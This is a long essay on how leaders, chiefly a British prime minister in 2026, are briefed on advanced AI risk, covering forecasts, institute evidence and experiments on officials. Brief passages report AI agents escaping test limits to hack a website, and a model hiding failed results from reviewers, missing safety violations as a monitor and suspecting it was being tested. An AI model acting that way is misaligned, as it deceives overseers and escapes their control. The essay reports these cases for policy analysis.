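China's Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen most senior officials, studies a subject together every month or two. On 25 April 2025 the subject was AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture, and the members discussed his advice. According to the official summary, Xi Jinping said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He wanted China to make its own advanced chips and basic software, and he called for systems to monitor risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

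Zheng's lecture was similar in form to the 1955 meeting where Mao's scientists brought uranium ore and a Geiger counter, but it was probably less important. The Politburo had already held a session on AI in October 2018, and staff usually prepare a leader's remarks in advance. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, also attended meetings with the premier in January 2025 and with Xi in February. By then, American limits on chip sales had been giving China a reason to pursue self-reliance for more than two years.

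Xi's commitments suggest that he regarded AI mainly as a powerful industrial technology. In August 2025 the government published a plan to spread AI through the economy, aiming for more than 70 per cent adoption of new devices and AI agents by 2027. A month earlier Xi had asked whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars. A leader who expected machines to begin designing their successors within a couple of years would probably have worried less about duplicated investment. But the only record of Xi's views is what the party chose to publish, and his private briefings may have been more alarming. He had agreed with Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

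### Burnham's autumn

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. That month several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Dame Chi Onwurah, a House of Commons committee chair, asked in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether AI companies' voluntary promises were still enough.

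The British government was cautious at first. On 14 September, a parliamentary committee demanded a full AI law (The News International, 2026, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*). A day later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By 22 September, Britain had still not signed a declaration led by Finland calling for AI to stay under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

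Ten weeks later Burnham made human control the core of his policy. He was interested in AI before he became alarmed about it, having promised in September to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the G20 presidency in 2027.

Warnings about AI reached him in between. On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks, and listed ten gaps in British law.

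### Four days in November

On Friday 27 November somebody attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state pensions and benefits. Officials took services offline as a precaution. Payments continued, but people could not make new claims or update old ones online. On the Monday, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. A minute later he said "we are confirming" it (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). His office's press notice that afternoon said only that the signs suggested it, since the investigation was still going on.

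On the Saturday he phoned Amodei and Hassabis. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he pressed them on what they saw in their own research, how worried they were about the pace, and what governments should do. On the Sunday he received a four-page briefing letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), and on the Monday he read parts of it aloud to the MPs.

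The attack probably affected the timing and audience of Burnham's warning more than the decision behind it. The dates make it unlikely that the attack frightened him into consulting experts and then issuing the warning. Four principles, a Cabinet committee and a named international agreement are a lot to settle in a weekend. Burnham told the committee that he had taken considerable advice and that conversations before the G20 had been pointing to a change of position. Officials may well have written the letter for publication, to set out advice he had already heard.

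Burnham was unusually open about who had influenced him. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records an exchange in which Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, asked about the laboratories. Burnham said that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed, and that "even they are becoming worried". He also credited the institute and other national leaders. He borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump, whose own language therefore seems to have changed since 2025.

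The attack suggested that criminals or hostile states were using AI tools, which is a serious problem but is little evidence of whether AI will soon build its own successors. Burnham linked the two by saying that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, which is more than six times the earlier monthly average. He gave no totals, and victims who have just read about AI attacks may be quicker to report one.

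### What the institute's directors wrote

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that the evidence suggested this was speeding up development. They were most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human direction. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had been Sunak's adviser on AI, and Nate Burnikell is its research director.

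They argued that AI might take over more and more of its own development, and so accelerate it, while people's ability to monitor the systems weakened. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

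Some of the evidence came from the companies, including Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that AI led. The rest came from the institute's own tests. It measures the length of the computer-security tasks that AI can finish unaided. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five. The yearly growth is:

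growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Eight months gives a factor of 2.8 and five months gives 5.3. The strongest models released since February were improving faster still.

The institute had also examined GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. By Faisal's account, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it acted as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of the transcripts, and in 51 per cent when it was also shown a model's written reasoning. This is a concern because companies increasingly use one AI to check another. In 85 per cent of runs the model suspected it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

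De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far automation would go, including whether AI could ever build better AI without people. They also used "highly uncertain" to describe their conclusion that AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

Those doubts faded as people repeated the warning. Burnham read both passages to the MPs in full, but added that self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed his remark to the institute. In his press statement, Burnham said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", without mentioning uncertainty. Einstein's warning about Germany grew stronger in the same way after 1939.

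The passages that Burnham read out also contained no request. De Zoete and Burnikell supplied the danger, and Burnham supplied the proposals.

### What Burnham promised and what he put off

Burnham announced four principles: control of AI at every level, openness by developers about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and AI for the public good. He wanted the G20 to adopt them in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact". The institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami on 14 and 15 December. He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and he ordered a review of every department's defences against cyberattack. His office also pointed to £500 million for testing AI and for cyber defence, but that money was already in the Budget before the letter.

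He did not promise an AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government would seek international agreement first. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government had already delayed this and was now delaying it again. The table compares his announcements with four of the gaps that Byrne's committee had named.

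| Gap in British law | Announcement on 30 November | Legal duty on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Power to obtain models for testing | An offer of the institute's help to companies | None |
| Independent checks of safety claims | A principle for the G20, with draft standards | None |
| Reporting of incidents | A principle for the G20; a cyber bill requiring reports of serious attacks within 24 hours | None specific to AI models |
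| Power to stop a dangerous system | None | None |

There is a reasonable case for waiting. Most of the leading laboratories are American, and a British law might only persuade them to keep their models out of Britain. China is also a member of the G20, so an agreement there could restrain both sides of the race that worried Vance. But the leaders' summit that Burnham will host is not until November 2027. If the institute's doubling time of five months holds, AI will by then finish security tasks more than five times as long as it can today. Burnham told the MPs that the world could not wait for the summit. A domestic law would also take time, which is a reason to start on it now.

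His first steps were cheap and easy to reverse, like Roosevelt's uranium committee. But he led his own committee, while Roosevelt appointed Lyman Briggs to lead the uranium committee.

### A weakness in encryption

Less than a week later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a warning that governments' own experts could check. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

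The cybersecurity news site The Record reported what the governments did in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Three days before the companies' statement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. After a briefing from the Americans, Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. In their joint statement, the two companies brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027.

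It may seem odd to hurry when nobody is in immediate danger, but an enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption fails. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that an organisation is already late if:

years its secrets must last + years needed to switch > years until someone can break the encryption

If a ministry must keep its secrets for ten years and needs five years to replace its systems, it has to be sure that its current encryption will be safe for fifteen years. A discovery that shortens the expected time until that encryption can be broken makes the switch urgent, even if no one can yet read the ministry's secrets.

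The companies' warning was persuasive largely because governments could check it and act on it, and fame and access had little to do with it. A government's cryptographers can check a mathematical weakness themselves, either line by line or by giving the discoverer a problem whose answer only the cryptographers know. Two laboratories had also found weaknesses separately. The request was specific, because the replacement standards existed and agencies already planned to adopt them. Because of the secrecy, however, outside mathematicians cannot yet check the claim, and the public learned the reason for the agency's advice three days after the advice itself.

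### The laboratories' interests

Critics of these warnings can point out that AI companies supplied much of the evidence and raised much of the alarm. Burnham said his statement drew on conversations with the companies, and some of the institute's figures came from them. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI and chairs a public research agency, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to remain the agency's chair, which Onwurah called "a clear conflict of interest".

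The companies may also profit from fear. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treats the "intelligence explosion" as one of the promises that keep the AI boom going. He describes a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The report came out in the month of Anthropic's share listing, in which the company hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. Byrne raised the missing evidence with Burnham, who replied by talking about his conversations with the laboratories.

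A laboratory's announcement of rapid progress is weaker evidence if the laboratory has other reasons to make it. Suppose a laboratory would announce rapid progress 90 per cent of the time if the progress were real, and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because investors like to hear about it. The announcement would then multiply the odds that the progress is real by only 1.5, which would raise a prime minister's estimate from 50 to 60 per cent.

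The objection is weaker against people who made sacrifices for what they said. The former employees who testified in October had given up their jobs. On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which looks costly for a company that had planned to list its shares that month. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Using their model, its forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so the sacrifice was modest.

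It also matters which claim a company is making, because outsiders can check some of them and not others.

| Claim | Main source | Who outside the companies has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up AI research | Company figures | METR, in a report with evidence removed |
| AI can do longer security tasks | The institute's tests | The institute itself |
| A new model misses violations and suspects tests | The institute's tests | The institute itself |
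| Some encryption in use is weak | Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement | Britain's cyber agency, according to The Record |
| AI could outrun human control | The institute's judgement | Nobody, since it is a forecast |

The forecast depends most on the first claim, and the companies hold nearly all the evidence about it. The institute's results on security tasks show fast progress but not its cause. Burnham therefore had good grounds for thinking that AI was improving quickly and that nobody could yet guarantee control of it, but weaker grounds for thinking that self-improvement was close. That was still enough to justify steps as modest as his.

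The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so even its own tests depend on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not get to test the companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit one. The institute did examine GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn, so OpenAI had not shut it out entirely. But a company that can choose which models outsiders see, and which pages of a report they may read, can influence how alarmed a prime minister becomes. Burnham listed independent checks among his principles but postponed the kind of law that could have required them.

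## How to brief a leader on advanced AI

The AI Security Institute's directors told Burnham that their main conclusion was "highly uncertain", and within a day others were repeating it without that caveat. Experiments on how officials handle evidence suggest that this happens easily and that advisers can reduce the risk by presenting the evidence differently.

### Experiments on officials

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested people at workshops where the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank pair government officials with researchers. At the main workshops, 162 of the 526 eligible people took part, during the breaks. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a development programme, saw a study's result, and then assigned probabilities again. The study's estimate and its confidence interval, the range that probably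 contains the true effect, varied at random from person to person.

How far people should move depends on how precise the new evidence is:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

k = (error in old estimate)² ÷ [(error in old estimate)² + (error in study)²]

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise test scores by 3 points, give or take 2, and a study finds 5 points. If the study is also uncertain by about 2 points, k, the weight the study should get, is 0.5 and the official should now expect 4. If the study is uncertain by 4 points, k is only 0.2 and the official should expect 3.4. The participants adjusted too little for such differences in uncertainty. They also changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Together, these two errors could lead people to overestimate an effect by almost 10 per cent, with a range of uncertainty 31 per cent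 too narrow.

Government officials knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but started out more optimistic and more certain. All the groups had much the same biases. The officials were mostly programme officers and mid-level staff, the kind of people who brief ministers, so an estimate can lose its uncertainty before it reaches a leader.

Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw the number of people in a study instead of the equivalent confidence interval. They also responded more to new evidence when they saw the range containing the middle half of the possibilities. An adviser could use both methods, though nobody seems to have tried them in warnings about new technology.

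The closest thing to an experiment on heads of government took place in Brazil, where mayors are directly elected and control a good deal of local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) offered 764 local officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. To get the results, officials had to give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up about $36 worth. They gave up more for the results of larger studies. Most changed their beliefs after seeing the results, but about a quarter did not.

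Vivalt and Coville found signs that officials preferred good news. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of this, but their test was not very precise. Both teams found that officials gave too little weight to how reliable a study was, so that finding is the safer one to rely on.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Where the mayor had not been invited, 32 per cent of municipalities were sending them. Attending the talk raised the chance by 10 percentage points, but since most invited mayors did not attend, being invited raised it by only about 4 points on average.

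One talk changed what governments did more than a year later. But the talk recommended reminder letters, which are cheap and easy to send, and several trials had already shown that they work. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that recommending the letters without any evidence might have worked as well. An adviser on advanced AI usually has a forecast instead of trials, and wants the leader to do something harder than send letters.

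The evidence on national leaders comes from archives. Keren Yarhi-Milo found that Carter, Reagan and Chamberlain trusted their own impressions of foreign leaders over their agencies' indicators, which suggests that a written estimate has to compete with the leader's own conversations. Burnham, for example, had phoned Amodei and Hassabis the day before he received the institute's letter.

### ControlAI and the lawmakers

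Two detailed accounts of briefing politicians on AI come from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez, describes meetings with members of the British parliaments and assemblies up to May 2025. About one in three agreed to support a public statement that acknowledges the risk of human extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Her second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that by February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings and the statement had more than 100 supporters. Staff and MPs who saw an early version of the statement had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

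Most of the lawmakers had used AI only for simple jobs such as help with a speech. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Lawmakers paid little attention to her own warnings, but they took notice when she showed them a list of the Nobel laureates and company heads who had given the same warning. One lawmaker interrupted her halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions a next step much earlier.

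The campaign grew slowly, then faster as supporters introduced her to colleagues. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters, and about 48.5 per cent of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. Both declared a conflict of interest because they belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

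An advocacy group wrote the two accounts, and neither it nor its assessors used a control group. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more worried about AI than those who ignore the invitation, and some would have signed anyway. Fake sexual images and rapid progress in AI were also in the news, as García Martínez acknowledges. ControlAI could have measured its effect by randomly choosing which lawmakers to approach first, as the researchers in Brazil did with their invitations.

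Signing is also a small commitment, and most signers were not top decision-makers. Ministers mostly hear from other people. Lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

### A specimen briefing

The table shows what a one-page briefing on advanced AI might contain in December 2026.

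| Part | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Claim | A 20 per cent chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Reason | AI seems to be helping at least one laboratory improve its models about twice as fast as before |
| Test | Government staff try this year's and last year's models on 50 of their own past problems |
| Contrary case | Research and business absorb new tools slowly, so better models may change little for years |
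| What would change the assessment | Laboratories' progress falls back to its old pace within a year, or speeds up again |
| Decision | A legal right for government testers to examine new models; it would take up parliamentary time and might delay some releases |
| Follow-up | One named official, who reports in three months |

Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait than many others in the field, gave about a 20 per cent chance of AI improving itself past every human expert before 2029. He gave this figure in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Other people's figures are far more alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. An adviser who begins with a sceptic's figure leaves the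 leader less to argue about, and a 20 per cent chance is already high.

A forecast can be proved wrong only if it states how large the change will be and when it will come, and small changes in wording can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for decision-makers, cites a large survey of experts whose median date for machines that can match people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines, was 2116. Prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in a survey a year before, so a leader should not treat any of these dates as settled.

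The experiments on officials suggest giving the arrival date of advanced AI as a range that people can picture. An adviser could say there is one chance in four that it arrives by 2029, an even chance by 2034 and three chances in four by 2045. A leader who hears three dates is less likely to remember only the middle one. The dates here are only an example.

### Counting sources

A leader can weigh an adviser's evidence by multiplying the odds, as Flerov could with the missing journal papers. If a prime minister thinks a warning has a 5 per cent chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 19. A report then arrives that is four times as likely to appear if the warning is true as if it is false. The odds become 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent, so the warning is still unlikely to be true but more than three times as likely as before.

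If a second, independent source finds the same thing and is just as reliable, the odds become 16 to 19, or about 46 per cent. But if the second source is only repeating the first report, it would say the same thing whether or not the warning was true, so the prime minister's estimate should stay at 17 per cent.

Leaders can easily mistake a repeated claim for a confirmed one. If five newspaper articles about one report were counted as five independent sources, the same prime minister's belief in the warning would rise from 5 to 98 per cent. Many sources are only partly independent. Two AI companies may measure different models, but both want investors to believe in fast progress. If the second company's report is only twice as likely when the warning is true as when it is false, the belief rises from 17 to about 30 per cent.

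Burnham's evidence on AI doing AI research came mostly from the AI companies, no matter which official or minister passed it on. The closest thing to a second source is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an evaluation organisation. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

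METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier pace, so that a year's progress took a little over six months. It was confident that extra computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. But other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, or a year's progress in about eight and a half months.

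According to Mowshowitz, METR had not expected to find much, which makes the result more persuasive than a similar announcement from a company. But METR could study only what Anthropic showed it. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the report had several plausible interpretations, and a prime minister cannot check them.

Anthropic's own index is weaker evidence because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. On that index, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

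### From 23 to 46 per cent

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents were finishing, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) sets out the main figures, from which it is easy to make a simple forecast.

The agents gained 23 percentage points in seven months, or about 3.3 a month. At that rate, they would gain the 44 points they still need to reach 90 per cent in about 13 months, in November 2027.

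A straight line must eventually pass 100 per cent, which is impossible, so forecasters often use a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off below its limit. On this curve the odds of success grow by the same factor each month. The odds were 23 to 77 in March, or 0.30, and 46 to 54 in October, or 0.85, which is 2.85 times higher. At 90 per cent the odds are 9, another 10.6 times higher:

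months needed = 7 × ln(10.6) ÷ ln(2.85) ≈ 16

The curve reaches 90 per cent in about February 2028. The two answers are only three months apart, which makes the forecast look much more reliable than it is.

A straight line and a logistic curve will each pass exactly through any two such points, so a perfect fit is no evidence for either. A curve that levels off at 60 per cent would fit just as well. If each measurement could be wrong by 5 percentage points, the true rise might be as small as 28 to 41 per cent or as large as 18 to 51, and the straight line would reach 90 per cent in anywhere from 8 to 26 months.

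OpenAI's figures for harder tasks show the problem. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same months. On the logistic curve, those tasks would reach 90 per cent in about 15 months, slightly before the easier ones, which is hard to believe.

The tasks also changed. Suppose researchers gave the agents 100 tasks in March and the agents finished 23. If the researchers then learned to hold back 50 tasks that the agents were bound to fail, the same agents would finish 23 of the remaining 50, or 46 per cent. This is an extreme case, and the models certainly improved between March and October, but The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise.

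Both points come from OpenAI alone. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explained how the company had measured earlier success rates. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the published rates left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The true rate is lower if agents fail more often on those tasks. People had also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are a stricter measure because they count only unaided successes.

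A single average also hides large differences between types of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model. An adviser should ask OpenAI for monthly figures on a fixed set of tasks, broken down by type, before showing a leader any curve.

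### A test that staff can repeat

A government can produce its own figures. Staff could take 50 problems that they solved in the past year and never published, such as a fault in a payments system or an error in a set of accounts. They would agree in advance what counts as a solution, then give the problems to the best available model and to one from a year earlier. Comparing the results would show how much the models had improved in that year, which a single demonstration cannot do.

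Fifty problems are enough to detect a large change. The typical error in a success rate p from n problems is:

error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model solves about half the problems it is given, the standard error of its measured success rate is about 7 percentage points with 50 problems and 16 with 10. Staff who use 50 problems could therefore usually tell a model that solves 46 per cent from one that solves 23 per cent, but a minister who tries three questions on a phone learns very little.

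This is a good test because it could prove the adviser wrong. If the new model does no better than the old one, the claim of rapid progress is weaker, at least for the government's own work. The test would not show whether AI can do AI research, and it might not include the companies' best unreleased models. It could also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, that AI research abilities are getting harder to measure, so staff would have to keep adding harder problems.

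### The contrary case

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will change society gradually. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between what a model can do, the products companies build with it, and the time people take to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and they argue that governments should build up their ability to cope with accidents and misuse instead of planning around superintelligence.

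Measurements of ordinary work give this view some support. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found little sign of sudden jumps in small groups of tasks, which they call crashing waves. Instead, ability rose steadily across many tasks at once. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025.

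A gradual rise in AI capability can still be fast. Mertens and colleagues expect that, if the trend continues, the best models will do most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard by 2030, with success rates of 88 to 97 per cent. A leader who hears only that there is "little evidence" of sudden jumps would miss this.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, well within many people's careers, and Erdil also gives a 20 per cent chance of something much faster. A government that fully accepts this view has time to prepare for the likely case, but it still needs a plan in case automation comes much sooner.

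AI research is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a company that uses its own models in its own laboratory does not have to wait for customers to change their habits. But research has slow parts too. Even if AI makes some of the work much faster, the rest sets a limit:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work still done at the old speed + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

If AI makes three-quarters of the work ten times faster but does not speed up the rest, the whole process goes only about three times faster. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research work in August. If that work had taken no time at all and nothing else had changed, research would have gone about 1.35 times faster, well short of METR's 1.9. AI may also have sped up much of the work that people still led, or one of the two figures may be inaccurate.

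*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one such slow part: researchers often need a long time to find out whether a change to a model improved it. The report also cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, six years of AI progress would happen in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent, and successful general forecasters gave 8 per cent. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

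The measure of discontinuity used for the atomic bomb counts how many years a technology has jumped ahead of its old trend. A year of AI progress at 1.9 times the old pace is a jump of 0.9 years, far short of the ten that AI Impacts required for even a moderate discontinuity. At a steady 1.9 times, AI would need about 11 years to get ten years ahead. If the pace doubled every year, to two, four and then eight times the old one, AI would be 11 years ahead after only three. The argument over gradual or sudden progress is therefore mostly about whether the speed-up will keep growing, and one year of data is not enough to tell.

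### Signposts, a decision and a name

People who disagree about the future can still agree on what would prove them wrong. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with AI researchers about this question. Some already saw a clear, continuous path to automated research, while others thought it would take what one called a "quantum leap".

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests for a break with past trends, two of which suit a leader's briefing. The first is whether simple extrapolations still predict how well models perform, which would mean progress is still orderly. The second is whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, which would mean it no longer is. The other three are whether safety checks keep pace with harm, whether computing power and energy still limit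 progress, and whether schools, courts and employers can adapt within years.

A useful signpost is one on which the two sides make different predictions. If AI research is starting to accelerate itself, an estimate like METR's should be well above 1.9 by the end of 2027. If AI is a normal technology, the estimate should stay about the same or fall. The adviser should write down these figures in advance and say how much each result would change the assessment.

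Someone outside the company should also judge the result. Anthropic has set itself a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Such a threshold is of little use to a government if the company and its reviewer cannot agree on whether it has been crossed.

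The briefing should then ask for one decision and say what it would cost, as Szilárd did when he asked for $2,000 worth of graphite. García Martínez advises advocates to decide beforehand which parts of a proposal are essential and which are not. In the specimen, the essential part is the testers' right to see new models. An adviser could compromise on how much time the testers have, or on which companies the law covers first.

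A briefing that recommends a policy should also cover its political drawbacks, which the leader will work out anyway. Companies may threaten to keep their models out of the country, and ministers will have to drop another bill to make time for it. An adviser who leaves these out will probably lose the argument as soon as someone else mentions them.

A decision also needs someone responsible for carrying it out, as became clear when the uranium work passed from Briggs to Bush. The official named in the last line of the briefing should have a budget, enough standing to see the leader again and a date for reporting back.

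### Where the bomb and radar are poor guides

Leaders in the 1940s could have outsiders check the evidence on uranium, as the MAUD Committee and the American National Academy of Sciences did. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's work, because the company owns the unreleased models and the internal records. AI companies now keep some of their work secret from governments as well as the public, whereas the uranium secrets were held by governments.

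The MAUD Committee first needed money for experiments, while a government today may first need the power to demand documents. Mowshowitz endorses a journalist's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full evidence. That would be a harsh step against a company that let METR in voluntarily, and other companies might respond by not inviting any outsiders.

The bomb also arrived all at once, at least for everyone outside the project, and Hiroshima ended the argument about whether it would work. AI may never have a day like that, because companies release a slightly better model every few months and people get used to each one. Each release does let a leader check last year's forecast against what happened, which Roosevelt could not do. But public releases may give a false sense of calm. METR's estimate of faster progress relied partly on models that Anthropic had not released,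 and Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would suggest steady progress with one jump.

Nobody could try out an atomic bomb, and Dowding funded radar without watching the test himself, but a prime minister can try a chatbot at any time. Since leaders trust what they have seen for themselves, a good or bad answer about chicken recipes may influence them more than METR's eleven weeks of work, even though it shows almost nothing about whether AI can do AI research. A leader could make better use of ten minutes by watching two models, released a year apart, attempt the same problem from the government's own files, with the official who solved it sitting alongside.

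Controlling AI would also be different from controlling nuclear weapons. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology because both could do irreversible harm, but notes that building a bomb takes rare materials and large plants, while people can copy a released model cheaply. Governments could hope to limit bombs by monitoring uranium. They can monitor the chips and data centres that companies need to train the largest models, but they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

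Szilárd, Lindemann and Watson-Watt asked governments to build something. Because companies are already building AI with their own money, many advisers today instead ask leaders to slow those companies down or inspect them. The closest wartime parallel is Niels Bohr, who failed to persuade Churchill to limit an arms race before it started. The methods that won money for radar may work less well for persuading leaders to restrain AI companies.
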